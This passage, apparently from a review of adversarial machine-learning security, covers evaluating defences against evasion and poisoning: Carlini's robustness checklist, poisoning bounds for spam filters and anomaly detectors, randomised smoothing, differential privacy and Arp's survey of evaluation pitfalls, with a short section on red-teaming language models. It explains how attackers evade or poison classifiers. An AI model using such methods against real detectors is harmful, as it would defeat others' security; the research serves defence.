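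In another comparison, eight spam filters performed almost equally well on unaltered mail but got worse at very different rates under attack. One filter stayed ahead at every attack strength, but all eight failed completely once the spammer could change between 30 and 50 words. The test therefore gave the designer a good reason to prefer that filter, but not to call it secure against a spammer who knows its weights.

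In their third example, faking one trait could be enough to fool a system that checks both a face and a fingerprint. Many people had accepted the informal argument that such a system should be harder to fool than one that checks either trait alone, because an impostor would have to fake both. Biggio and colleagues took a system set to accept one ordinary impostor in 1,000 and simulated impostors who had a perfect copy of one trait. About 10% got in with a copied face and about 70% with a copied fingerprint. The system combined two similarity scores, so an excellent match on one could make up for a poor match on the other. Biggio and colleagues concede that assuming a perfect copy may be too pessimistic, since real fakes are rarely perfect. But the designers of such a system would still want to know that its security depends on the quality of a single fake.

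The framework leaves a good deal to judgement. Its stated limitations are that the results depend on the data used and that the guidelines for simulating attacks are only general. Someone still has to decide which attackers to consider, and a designer who tests for evasion without thinking of poisoning will miss any weakness to poisoning.

### Checks on the test itself

Testing can go wrong in ways that flatter the defence. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, compiled a checklist for people who test defences against adversarial examples, mainly for image classifiers. They wrote it because other researchers had quickly found errors or gaps in the evaluations of most proposed defences. One common measure of robustness is the worst-case loss

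$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,\text{dist}(x,x')<\varepsilon} L(f(x'),y)\right],$$

where *f* is the model, *L* the penalty for a wrong answer, and *ε* the limit on how far the attacker may move an input *x*. Computing the maximum exactly usually takes far too long, so testers search for a damaging *x′* and use the worst one they find. The true maximum is at least that bad. A careless search can therefore only make the model look more robust than it is.

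The most important item is the adaptive attack. Researchers developed the standard attacks against earlier defences, so a new defence may stop them by accident. Gradient masking is a typical example. Many attacks follow the model's gradient step by step towards an input that the model misclassifies, and some defences disturb the gradient so that it no longer leads there. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who knows about the defence can look for them in another way. Carlini and colleagues want testers to ask why a defence might stop existing attacks and then design new attacks that avoid that obstacle.

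A search may also stop too early. Testers check for this by doubling the number of steps. If the attack then succeeds more often, the original search had not converged. On two common image datasets, gradient-based attacks generally need fewer than 1,000 steps, although in one case researchers needed a million.

Another check is to remove the limit *ε*. An attacker who may change an image without restriction can turn it plain grey or into a picture of something else, so the attack should eventually succeed every time. If its success rate levels off at 60%, say, something is wrong with the attack, and its failures at smaller limits are not evidence that the defence works.

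Testers should also compare white-box and black-box attacks on the same inputs. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can and more, so white-box attacks should do at least as well. When a black-box attack succeeds on inputs where a gradient-based white-box attack fails, gradient masking is probably the cause.

Some faults lie in details that a paper does not mention, which is why Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to release their code and trained models. Without these, others must rebuild a defence before they can test it. One team that re-examined a set of published defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

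The checklist also covers how testers combine results from several attacks. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on half of the test images. If they succeed on the same half, the model withstands both attacks on the other half, but if they succeed on different halves, an attacker who tries both can fool the model on every image. The average success rate per attack is 50% in either case, so Carlini and colleagues ask testers to count the model as failing on an image if any attack succeeds on it.

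They warn readers not to follow the list mechanically, and call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. Some strong defences do not meet every item, and a useless defence could probably meet them all. The checks can reveal a bad test, but passing them does not show that a defence is good.

### What carries over to language models

Several of these checks rely on measuring the distance between the original input and the altered one. Adversarial text has no natural measure of this distance, so testers of language models have to drop or redesign some of the checks.

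Adaptive attacks, released code and precise threat models can be used to evaluate language models as well as image models. Adaptation seems at least as necessary for language models, since Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 recent defences with attacks tuned to each. Testers can still check that an attack does better with more computing power. But *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) warns that following the older practices is generally not enough for language models, and that adaptive evaluation takes considerable human effort. That effort is much harder to test than a program's search, because a tester can double the number of search steps but can't easily tell whether a person has run out of ideas.

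The unlimited attack has no direct counterpart in prompt injection, but a tester could let the attacker write the user's instructions as well as the planted text. If the model still does not carry out the attacker's action, it may be unable to do so at all, in which case its earlier resistance was not due to the defence.

Comparing white-box with black-box attacks also becomes less informative for text. The white-box attacker still has every advantage in principle, but text consists of separate words, and a gradient is only a rough guide to which word to try next. If a person without access to the model finds an attack that the gradient search missed, the reason may be a weak search rather than gradient masking.

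In their 2019 list, Carlini and colleagues also ask testers to report accuracy on unaltered inputs, because a defence that ruins ordinary performance may be useless. This becomes more important for language models, where the equivalent measure is how often the model refuses. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which tested two language models from Anthropic, found that much of Fable 5's apparent robustness to adaptive search came from declining to engage. A model that refuses more requests will score better in such a test, even if it is no harder to break when it does engage.

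The same study gives a reason to repeat evaluations. The success rate of its attacks fell from 5.76% on Opus 4.8 to 2.72% on Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% on the next point release. For the attack that takes the least effort, a single attempt at persuasion, the rate rose from 0.42% on Fable 5 to 7.63% on the point release. Relying on the Fable 5 results for the point release would have badly underestimated the risk. This repeats the cycle that Barreno and colleagues described, except that the developer may have changed the system for reasons unrelated to the attacks.

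### How much a failed attack should count

Written out as an argument, the case for systematic evaluation has five premises.

1. A security claim covers every attack that the threat model allows, so a single success refutes it.
2. Attackers look for the inputs that make a technique fail, however rare those inputs are in ordinary use.
3. An attack can fail because the tester ran it badly as well as because the defence is strong.
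4. A search with stated limits and built-in checks makes bad testing less likely, and easier for outsiders to notice.
5. Attackers will know, or find out, how the technique works.

If all five are true, a few failed attacks are weak evidence of security, and a thorough search that outsiders can inspect is much better evidence.

Attackers look for rare failures, which random testing can miss. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

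The possibility of bad testing does more of the work, and a little probability shows how. Let *p* be the probability, before testing, that a defence has a weakness within the threat model, and let *s* be the probability that the search would find such a weakness. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of a weakness is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}.$$

Suppose the initial probability of a weakness, *p*, is 0.5, and let *s* be the probability that a search finds a weakness if there is one. A few tricks tried by hand might have an *s* of 0.2, and their failure lowers the probability of a weakness only to 0.44. The failure of a search with an *s* of 0.9 lowers it to 0.09. If *p* is instead 0.9, because so many published defences have turned out to be weak, the better search still leaves a probability of 0.47. The 2019 checks help to reveal when *s* is small, but they cannot establish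 that it is large, and researchers disagree about whether any test can.

A defender of informal analysis might reply that designers learn more from real attacks than from imagined ones, so it is better to deploy the filter and respond to what happens. The history of image spam gives this some support. Biggio and Roli date image spam to 2005, when spammers began putting their text inside pictures. Filter designers responded with software that reads text in images, and spammers added visual noise to defeat it. Designers then trained classifiers on the look of the pictures, and the volume of image spam later declined.

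Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, give the same account but leave open whether the filters were responsible, since image spam was also slower to make and more expensive to send. They mention theoretical models in which a defence that only reacts can compete with one that anticipates attacks. They claim only that anticipating attacks makes attackers spend more time, skill and resources on finding the next weakness. Reacting may well take fewer resources where the first successful attack does little harm, but, like retraining, it can't protect files that have already leaked.

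### An attacker who knows the design

The remaining premise, that attackers know how the technique works, is the one critics most often call unrealistic. Security researchers call it Kerckhoffs's principle, after an 1883 writer on cryptography. Carlini and colleagues apply it even to black-box threat models, arguing that even if an attacker cannot see a model's parameters, defenders should not expect to keep the defence algorithm secret.

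The principle allows some secrets, such as the key to a cipher whose workings are public. According to Carlini and colleagues, the defender must be able to replace such a secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker must be unable to extract it by querying the system. Random numbers that a defence draws afresh for each input can meet both conditions. A fixed random number that it adds to every output fails the second, because an attacker can find it by comparing the actual output with the expected one.

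Graham's filter relies on secret information that its users cannot easily replace, such as the names of their friends and the vocabulary of their work. Spammers who receive some feedback can also learn which messages get through, and Barreno and colleagues mention bounced emails and remotely loaded images as two sources of that feedback.

The objection is that few attackers know nearly this much. The evidence in the previous section supports it, at least for phishing and for the systems in the surveys by Grosse and colleagues. Advocates of systematic evaluation have several answers.

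Biggio, Corona and colleagues concede that assuming an attacker has perfect knowledge may be too pessimistic, but point out that it gives a lower bound on the classifier's performance under attack. If a filter still catches 80% of spam from the best-informed attacker, it will catch at least 80% from any other attacker under the same limits. This holds only if the testers found the strongest attack. The bound is also useful only when the result is good, since a filter that fails against a perfectly informed attacker may still do well against an ignorant one.

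Secrecy may also protect less than it seems to. An attacker who cannot see a classifier can train a substitute on similar data, design an attack against the substitute, and use it on the real one. Biggio, Corona and colleagues reliably evaded classifiers this way in experiments that included detectors of malicious PDF files. Their attacker knew the learning algorithm and the features but not the trained parameters or the original training data. The phishing contest of 2021 also suggests that secrecy offers limited protection, since contestants who did not know how the detectors worked still got past all seven.

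A third answer is that a secret can fail suddenly. A filter that relies on a hidden rule can become useless as soon as the rule leaks, whereas one whose resistance comes from its accuracy may decline gradually as attackers improve. Biggio, Corona and colleagues accept that designers may rely on secrets that they can justify.

These answers are convincing about a technique's design but less so about its trained parameters. A company may have good reason to think that its model's weights will stay private, and Carlini and colleagues themselves say that protecting a particular spam detector from people without access to the model calls for a very different evaluation from a worst-case study. But weights make a poor secret key, because retraining costs money and attackers can approximate a model from its outputs.

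Testers can avoid much of this dispute by running the evaluation at several levels of attacker knowledge, as Biggio, Corona and colleagues recommend. Suppose a filter catches 90% of spam from attackers who know only its design and 40% from attackers who also know its weights. Then 50 of those 90 percentage points depend on keeping the weights secret, and whoever deploys the filter can decide whether it is reasonable to rely on that secrecy.

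## The case for formal threat models and proved bounds

When all of a tester's attacks fail, a better tester might still have succeeded. Advocates of formal threat models want to remove this doubt by proving a limit on the harm that any attacker covered by the threat model can cause, including attackers who use methods nobody has thought of yet.

A hypothetical spam filter adds up a weight for each word in a message and blocks every message scoring above 5. One spam message scores 9, and the spammer may add or remove at most three words. If the three largest weights in the filter, ignoring their signs, are 1.5, 1.2 and 1.0, the spammer can lower the score by at most 3.7. The score stays at 5.3 or above, so the filter blocks the message whichever words the spammer picks. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 20 trillion ways to change three of them. This proof covers them all,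 while testing a million would cover only one in 20 million. But the proof does not cover a spammer who changes four words or puts the text in a picture.

Kloft and Laskov (2012) argue in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* that security "guarantees cannot be established experimentally", because security concerns events that could happen, not only those that happen on average. They doubt that anyone could prove something useful about every attack in every circumstance, so they recommend analysing specific attacks on specific algorithms. In 2013, Joseph and colleagues also named formal approaches with provable guarantees as a research priority.

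### The evasion and poisoning games

A formal threat model has to specify who chooses what, in which order, and with what information. Barreno and colleagues do this by writing evasion and poisoning as games between a defender and an attacker, and they call the evasion game exploratory.

1. The defender chooses a learning procedure *H*, which turns training data into a classifier.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure *A*ₑ for producing the inputs that the classifier will meet.
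3. A training set *X* comes from a distribution *P*ₜ that the attacker does not influence.
4. The defender's procedure produces the classifier *f* = *H*(*X*).
5. The attacker's procedure uses what the attacker knows about *X* and *f* to produce a new distribution, *P*ₑ = *A*ₑ(*X*, *f*).
6. The classifier labels a set *E* of inputs from *P*ₑ, and the players add up the cost of its answers:

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in E} C(x, f(x), y)$$

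Here *C* is the defender's cost when the classifier answers *f*(*x*) for an input *x* whose true label is *y*. For simplicity, Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses.

The poisoning game differs in two moves. In the second move, the attacker also chooses a procedure *A*ₜ for manipulating the training data, and in the third, *A*ₜ determines *P*ₜ. The attacker can therefore influence both the classifier and the inputs it must classify.

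The defender commits to a procedure before the attacker chooses one, which fits the assumption that attackers know the design. The cost function expresses the attacker's goal. A fraudster with one false invoice assigns nearly all the cost to that message, whereas a bulk spammer spreads it over millions. The attacker's procedure may include querying the classifier if the threat model allows it. Barreno and colleagues also describe repeated games, in which both players remember earlier rounds and try to minimise their total cost.

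These games are a framework and do not themselves limit the harm. To turn them into a security claim, somebody has to specify a set 𝒜 of procedures that the attacker may use and a number *B* such that

$$\max_{A\in\mathcal{A}} \; \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(H,A)] \le B.$$

Testing gives a lower bound on this maximum, and a proof gives an upper bound. Doing both is useful because, if the bounds are close, the tester's attack must be nearly the strongest possible and the proof cannot be much too pessimistic.

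The set 𝒜 also depends on what the attacker knows, which researchers often describe loosely. *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) represents each source of information as an oracle, an imaginary machine that the attacker can query. One oracle dominates another if the attacker can efficiently calculate the second oracle's answers from the first's. For example, a model's parameters dominate its scores, which dominate its final answer. Some sources can't be ranked, because an attacker can't calculate a model's training data from its design, or the reverse. An oracle can also track how many queries the attacker has left. With these definitions, researchers don't have to agree on what "grey-box" means to see that a proof against one attacker also covers any attacker who is less informed but otherwise the same.

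### A limit that no learner can beat

Some proofs are bad news for defenders. Kearns and Li published one in 1993 about poisoning, using a framework called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In this framework, a learner succeeds if it has a high probability of finding a classifier that errs on at most a share ε of new examples. The attacker controls a share β of the training data and may choose both the examples and their labels. As Barreno and colleagues report the result, the attacker can in general prevent success if

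$$\beta \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) gives the central step of the argument. Suppose that either of two rules might be correct and that they disagree only about one kind of message, say newsletters from a particular shop, which make up a share ε of all mail. The attacker controls a share β of the training data and fills it with these newsletters under the wrong label. Correctly labelled newsletters make up (1 − β)ε of the data. If β = (1 − β)ε, the learner sees both labels equally often and cannot tell which is correct. The threshold is therefore β = ε/(1 + ε). Collecting more data does not help, because the proportions stay the same.

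For an error rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.01/1.01, or about 0.99%. At that threshold, the attacker writes 100 of 10,100 training messages and honest people write the other 10,000. If 1% of the honest messages are newsletters, the learner has 100 newsletters with the right label and 100 from the attacker with the wrong one. If it picks the wrong label, it will misclassify every newsletter, which is 1% of the honest mail.

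A learner can do better by flipping a coin for each newsletter. It then gets only half of them wrong, an error rate of 0.5%. For learners that may answer at random, the threshold for an error rate of ε therefore rises to 2ε/(1 + 2ε), which is 1.96% when ε is 1%. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives this threshold for sets of possible rules that meet a mild technical condition.

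Researchers are still improving the guarantees that learners can achieve. According to *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026), if an attacker supplies a fraction β of the training data, the lowest error that a learner with fixed answers can guarantee is about β/(1 − β). A learner that randomizes its answers can guarantee at best half of that. An attacker who supplies 1% of the training data can thus force an error of about 1.01% on the best learner with fixed answers and about 0.51% on the best one with random answers. The paper presents an algorithm that comes as close to the lower limit as its user likes, although halving the remaining gap takes about four times as many examples.

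These figures describe the best possible learner, and an ordinary one may do far worse. SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail when Nelson and colleagues supplied 1% of its training messages. Barreno and colleagues point out that not all learning systems fit the PAC framework, but within the framework the result can save a designer a lot of work. A designer who wants to guarantee an error rate of 0.1% from a filter with fixed answers has to keep attackers from writing one in every thousand training messages, because no algorithm can guarantee that rate otherwise.

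### A detector that follows a moving average

Laskov and Kloft wanted proofs about methods people use in practice. Their 2012 paper applies every step of their framework, from specifying the attacker to testing the bound, to a simple and widely used kind of intrusion detector.

The detector represents each request to a web server as a point in space. It calculates the mean *c* of *n* normal points, accepts any new point within distance *r* of that mean, and raises an alarm about the rest. Because normal traffic changes over time, the detector keeps updating the mean with the points it accepts.

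The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular harmful point outside this circle. The attacker knows the algorithm, the training data and the current position of the mean, and can add points but not change or delete existing ones. Kloft and Laskov argue that this much knowledge is realistic, since someone who eavesdrops on the traffic to a server can collect roughly the same data as its detector. They also assume that the *n* initial points are clean and that *r* stays fixed. Operators usually set the radius by hand, and attackers could also poison a radius that adapted to the data.

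The attacker must place each point within *r* of the mean, because a rejected point has no effect on it. The point within that distance that moves the mean furthest in the desired direction lies at the edge of the circle, on the line from the mean to the harmful point. The best attack is to send a point there, wait for the mean to move, and repeat.

Suppose the detector keeps all its data. The first attack point joins *n* others and moves the mean by *r*/(*n* + 1), the second moves it by *r*/(*n* + 2), and so on. After *i* attack points, the total shift is

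$$r\sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{1}{n+k} \;\le\; r\ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right).$$

The inequality holds because each term 1/(*n* + *k*) is smaller than the area under the curve 1/*x* between *n* + *k* − 1 and *n* + *k*, and these areas add up to the logarithm. To shift the mean by *D* radii, the attacker therefore needs at least *n*(e^*D* − 1) points. For a shift of 2*r* from *n* = 100, this is 639 points, while the exact sum gives 643. Nelson and Joseph had already found this exponential growth in 2006. It makes large shifts harder for the attacker, but a detector that never discards old points also adapts more and more slowly to genuine changes in traffic, which defeats the purpose of updating it.

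Now suppose that the detector has a fixed window of *n* points, so that something has to leave whenever a new point enters. In the simplest version, it removes the equivalent of one point at the current mean:

$$c' = c + \frac{1}{n}(x-c)$$

Each attack point lies at a distance *r* from the mean, so it moves the mean by *r*/*n*, however many points came before it. The table gives the number of attack points needed when *n* = 100. A shift of 2*r* then takes only 200 points.

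| Shift needed | All data kept (lower bound) | Fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18*r* | 20 | 18 |
| 1*r* | 172 | 100 |
| 2*r* | 639 | 200 |
| 4*r* | 5,360 | 400 |

If the detector removes a random point instead, the result is the same on average. Kloft and Laskov treat removing the oldest point similarly, but their update formula implies that this is worse for the defender. The oldest points are the honest ones, which slow the mean's shift, so the attacker gains more by replacing them. If those points are centred on the original mean, a shift of 2*r* takes about 117 attack points.

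Removing the point nearest to the new arrival was less secure than the simplest rule when the data had enough dimensions, although a designer could easily argue that it is safer because it preserves variety in the window. Kloft and Laskov could not solve this case exactly, so they calculated the best single step and repeated it 500 times on artificial data. The mean moved at a steady rate, and faster when the points had more dimensions.

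**An attacker with part of the traffic.** So far every new point has come from the attacker, which is too pessimistic for a busy server. Let ν be the attacker's share of new points, and let *D* be the mean's present shift in radii. An attack point pushes the mean forward by 1/*n* of a radius. A normal point comes, on average, from the original centre, so it pulls the mean back by *D*/*n*. The expected shift after one more point is

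$$\mathbb{E}[D_{i+1}] = \left(1-\frac{1-\nu}{n}\right)\mathbb{E}[D_i] + \frac{\nu}{n}.$$

The push and pull balance when ν = (1 − ν)*D*. The expected shift therefore never exceeds

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu},$$

no matter how long the attack lasts. With 5% of the traffic, the attacker can expect to move the mean by at most 0.053*r*, and with 20% by at most 0.25*r*. An expected shift of 2*r* would require two thirds of the traffic. For the defender, this is much better than the logarithmic bound, which only makes the attack slow.

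The result limits the average shift, and the actual shift fluctuates around that average. Kloft and Laskov prove that the fluctuations disappear as the window grows, but in a small window they are large enough that a patient attacker could wait for a favourable one. With a window of 100 points, 5% hostile traffic and normal data spread evenly over a flat disc, the standard deviation works out at about 0.04*r*, not much less than the maximum average shift.

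The derivation also assumes that the detector accepts every normal point. Once the circle has moved, though, some normal points lie outside it, and they stop pulling the mean back because the detector rejects them. Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to monitor false alarms and restore an earlier, safe version of the detector if more than a share α of normal points trigger one. The limit on the expected shift then becomes

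$$\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}.$$

With 5% hostile traffic and a false-alarm limit of 0.5%, this is 0.058*r*, only slightly more than before.

Kloft and Laskov tested the bound on 2,950 normal requests, drawn from ten days of a research institute's web traffic, and 69 examples of 20 real exploits. The exploits lay surprisingly close to the circle, so an attacker had to shift the mean by only 0.058 to 0.179 radii to get one accepted. As the first row of the table shows, keeping all the data hardly helps at such short distances, so the exponential bound, though correct, gives almost no protection against these exploits.

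The attacker's share of the traffic matters much more. Setting ν/(1 − ν) equal to the required shift gives a critical share for each exploit, ranging from 5.5% to 15.2%. Kloft and Laskov simulated attacks for the exploits at the two extremes. For the most distant exploit, the predicted share was 15.2%, and the attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. For the closest, the predicted share was 5.5%, and the attack succeeded with 6% and failed with 4.5%. The predictions match the simulations impressively well, although all the traffic came from one institute.

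They also tried to build poisoned requests out of real ones for an attacker with full control. This is harder than moving points, since not every point corresponds to a valid request. The attack progressed at about half the rate of the simplest theoretical case, but it still worked for all 20 exploits after replacing between 2% and 35% of the 250 training points.

### Randomised smoothing

Kloft and Laskov's limits on poisoning rely on the simplicity of the detector. Large neural networks are too complex to analyse in the same way. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by treating the network as a black box and using its outputs on noisy inputs to certify robustness against evasion. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the version described here.

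Let *f* be any classifier. To classify an image *x*, the defender makes many copies of it, adds random noise to each, asks *f* about every copy, and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. Call the resulting smoothed classifier *g*, and let *p* be the probability that *f* gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. If *p* is above one half, then *g* gives the same answer for every altered image within a distance

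$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

of the original. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.92), for instance, is about 1.41. The distance is the ordinary Euclidean one: square the change in every pixel value, add up the squares, and take the root.

To see why, think of the noisy copies as a cloud centred on *x*. Moving *x* by a distance *d* moves the whole cloud, but the new cloud still overlaps with the old one. The worst case for the defender is a classifier whose boundary is a flat wall at right angles to the movement. In that case, the share of the cloud on the winning side falls from *p* to

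$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

which reaches one half exactly when *d* = *R*. Any other classifier with the same *p* loses no more of the cloud than this.

Suppose σ is 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and *f* gives the same answer for 950 of 1,000 noisy copies. The defender cannot know *p* exactly from a sample, but can say with more than 99.9% confidence that it is at least 0.92. The certified radius is then 0.5 × 1.41, or about 0.70. No attack within this distance can change *g*'s answer, even if the attacker knows the network's parameters.

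A radius of 0.70 covers very small changes to every pixel in a large image at once, but not turning a single pixel from black to white, which changes three colour values from 0 to 1 and gives a distance of 1.73. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier's exact output, and a defender who estimates that output from a sample will occasionally get it wrong.

Noise makes images harder to recognise, so a larger σ can extend the radius but usually lowers accuracy. Cohen and colleagues measured the result by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least a given radius. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they reached 49% at a radius of 0.5. By 2022 a group that included Carlini had raised this to 71%, mainly by using a separate model to remove the noise before classification. Fenaux and Kerschbaum consider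 provable defences impractical because the extra queries multiply the computation needed to run a model by several orders of magnitude. The 1,000 copies in the example increase it a thousandfold, which might be acceptable for checking one passport photograph but hardly for checking every email.

### Differential privacy

A third kind of guarantee concerns what an attacker can learn about the training data. In a membership inference attack, the attacker uses a trained model to work out whether a particular record was in its training set. The record might be a confidential email for a spam filter, or a patient's file for a medical model. Differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how well any such attack can work.

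The basic requirement is that no single record should make much difference to the outcome of training. Let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let *X* and *X′* be any two datasets that differ only in that one of them contains an extra record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(X)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(X')\in S]+\delta,$$

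and the same holds with *X* and *X′* exchanged. Here ε measures the loss of privacy and has nothing to do with the error rate in Kearns and Li's result. The small number δ allows for rare exceptions. Developers usually achieve this by limiting how far each training example can change the model's parameters and adding random noise to every update.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. An attacker looks at the trained model and decides whether the record was in the data. The models that make the attacker answer "yes" form a set *S*, to which the definition applies. The attacker's true positive rate, the probability of saying "yes" when the record was there, therefore satisfies

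$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta,$$

where FPR is the probability of saying "yes" when it was not.

If a model is differentially private with ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of the records outside the training set as members can correctly identify at most 2.7% of those inside it. If a record is equally likely to be in or out, the attacker's chance of being right is at most e/(1 + e), or 73%, compared with 50% for guessing. The bound holds however much computing power the attacker has and whatever else they know about the other records. With ε = 8, the highest possible accuracy rises to 99.97%, which is hardly a limit, so a developer who announces that a model is differentially private without giving ε tells the public very little.

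Differential privacy also gives some protection against poisoning, because it limits the effect of any single record, including an attacker's. If δ is 0, adding *k* records can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^(*k*ε). With ε = 0.1, five poisoned records can raise a 1% chance of failure to at most 1.65%. With the 101 messages that Nelson and colleagues sent to SpamBayes, the factor would be more than 24,000, so the guarantee would be worthless.

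### What a proof buys and what it needs

A correctly proved bound holds against every attack the threat model allows, including those not yet invented. Any disagreement is then about the premises, some of which a defender can monitor. For example, the operators of Kloft and Laskov's detector could hold back new data for a day and estimate the false alarm rate before letting the detector learn from that data.

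Proofs also help designers decide what to change. A designer with only a list of successful attacks on the moving-average detector might have tried one rule after another for discarding old points. The analysis shows that a larger window slows the attack, while limiting the attacker's share of the traffic can stop it.

A proved bound depends on the attacker staying within the set that the proof covers, and critics dispute how often real attackers do. A defender may sometimes be able to enforce this limit. A mail provider can cap the number of messages that each sender contributes to training, although this will not help much if the attacker can open thousands of accounts. But nobody can prevent a phisher from changing an image by more than 0.70. Some researchers prefer to put guarantees in the software around a model, where they are easier to enforce.

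The proof must also cover the property that matters. A certificate from randomised smoothing guarantees that an answer will not change, but the answer may be wrong. A classifier that labelled every file harmless would receive the strongest possible certificate for each one, which is why Cohen and colleagues counted only correctly labelled images. Similarly, differential privacy does not stop a model from revealing a fact that appears in thousands of records.

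The deployed system also has to match the mathematics. Kloft and Laskov assume that normal traffic keeps the same average throughout the attack, yet operators update such detectors because normal traffic changes. If normal traffic drifts towards a harmful point without the attacker's help, the bound on the attacker's shift doesn't cover that part of the movement. Similarly, a programmer who reuses the same random noise for every image has not implemented the procedure in the smoothing theorem.

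Someone also has to check the proof. After deriving the limit ν/(1 − ν), Kloft and Laskov write that an attack fails if the distance to the harmful point is smaller than this number, when they mean larger. They state it correctly later in the paper, and the slip does not affect their results. But an operator who copied the first version into a monitoring tool would get warnings only about the attacks that cannot succeed.

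## How often published studies leave gaps in their security analysis

The slip in Kloft and Laskov's paper is easy to find because they wrote out every step of their argument. It is harder to find a gap when researchers leave out part of a security analysis, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. Several groups have searched published studies for such gaps and counted them.

### Many papers and few working detectors

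In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why machine learning was harder to use for network intrusion detection than in areas where it was succeeding commercially, such as product recommendation. Researchers had published many detectors that learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything unusual, but hardly anyone ran one on a working network.

One reason is that errors have worse consequences in security. A shopper can ignore a bad recommendation, but an analyst has to investigate every false alarm, and a missed attack can do serious damage. Because attacks are rare, false alarms can also easily outnumber real ones. Arp and colleagues give the example of a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events. With 100 harmless events for every attack, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones. With 10,000 harmless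 events for every attack, the number of false alarms rises to 10,000, which is too many for anyone to read.

An anomaly is not necessarily an attack. An employee who backs up a laptop for the first time produces unusual traffic, while a careful intruder may produce none. Sommer and Paxson used the term "semantic gap" for the difficulty of turning a report of unusual activity into something an operator can act on. They also pointed out that people wanted anomaly detectors to find something new, but learning algorithms are better at recognising more of what they have already seen.

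Sound evaluation was also difficult. Real traffic contains private information, so few organisations share it, and the public datasets were old and partly artificial. Traffic also varies so much that a good result on one network may not hold on another. Sommer and Paxson wanted researchers to describe the threat model and to explain why a detector works, in addition to reporting its scores. But they considered deliberate evasion less urgent than the other problems, because evasion takes effort and most attackers were not targeting particular victims.

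The shortage of deployments may not have lasted. By 2023, nearly every major vendor was marketing AI-driven threat analysis, according to *Taking the Red Pill* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2023). But marketing is poor evidence that evaluation has improved. In *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix*, Biggio (2024) still thought that learning had been held back in security because the data go out of date quickly as monitored systems change and attackers adapt.

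### Ten pitfalls in thirty papers

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* looked for such problems across computer security. Arp and colleagues skimmed ten years of papers from the four leading security conferences and picked 30 that used machine learning prominently. Six of these are about malware detection, and there are four each on intrusion detection, finding vulnerabilities in code, and website fingerprinting (using encrypted traffic to work out which site somebody is visiting). The rest cover subjects such as online scams and ad blocking.

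Two reviewers from a pool of six read each paper, and a third helped them settle disagreements. The reviewers decided whether each of ten pitfalls affected all of the experiments, had been partly addressed, or was absent. They gave authors the benefit of the doubt, and counted a pitfall as absent if the authors had narrowed their claims to allow for it. They revised their definitions twice and rechecked the finished reviews each time.

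The table shows the share of papers in which each pitfall was fully present. The figures come from *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024), the later journal version.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Fully present |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent the real problem | 60% |
| Data snooping | The model learns from information it would not have in practice | 57% |
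| Laboratory-only evaluation | Nobody tests the system realistically or discusses its practical limits | 47% |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The chosen score hides what matters in use | 33% |
| Spurious correlations | The model learns a shortcut unrelated to the task | 20% |
| Inappropriate baseline | The study lacks a proper comparison with other methods | 20% |
| Inappropriate threat model | The study ignores attacks on the learning itself | 17% |
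| Label inaccuracy | Some of the labels are wrong or unstable | 10% |
| Biased parameter selection | The researchers tune settings on the test data | 10% |
| Base rate fallacy | The researchers forget how rare attacks are | 10% |

Some figures are much higher if they include papers in which a pitfall was only partly present. Sampling bias then affects 90% of papers and data snooping 73%, while laboratory-only evaluation and inappropriate threat models each affect more than half. The increase is especially large for threat models, from 17% (five papers) to more than half (at least sixteen). At least eleven papers therefore got a milder rating, for example because they had addressed part of the problem. Every paper had at least three pitfalls, and only 22% of the instances were discussed in the papers' text.

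Arp and colleagues also asked 135 of the papers' authors for their views. The 49 who replied had written 13 of the 30 papers, and the views of the other 86 are unknown. Respondents' agreement with the findings averaged 63%. All of them accepted that their own paper might suffer from at least one pitfall. They admitted to 2.77 on average, while the reviewers had found at least three in every paper. 92% of respondents agreed that laboratory-only evaluation was common in the field.

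### Android malware from two kinds of store

Arp and colleagues reran experiments in four areas to see how much these pitfalls matter. The Android malware experiment shows how easily a detector can learn to recognize something other than malware.

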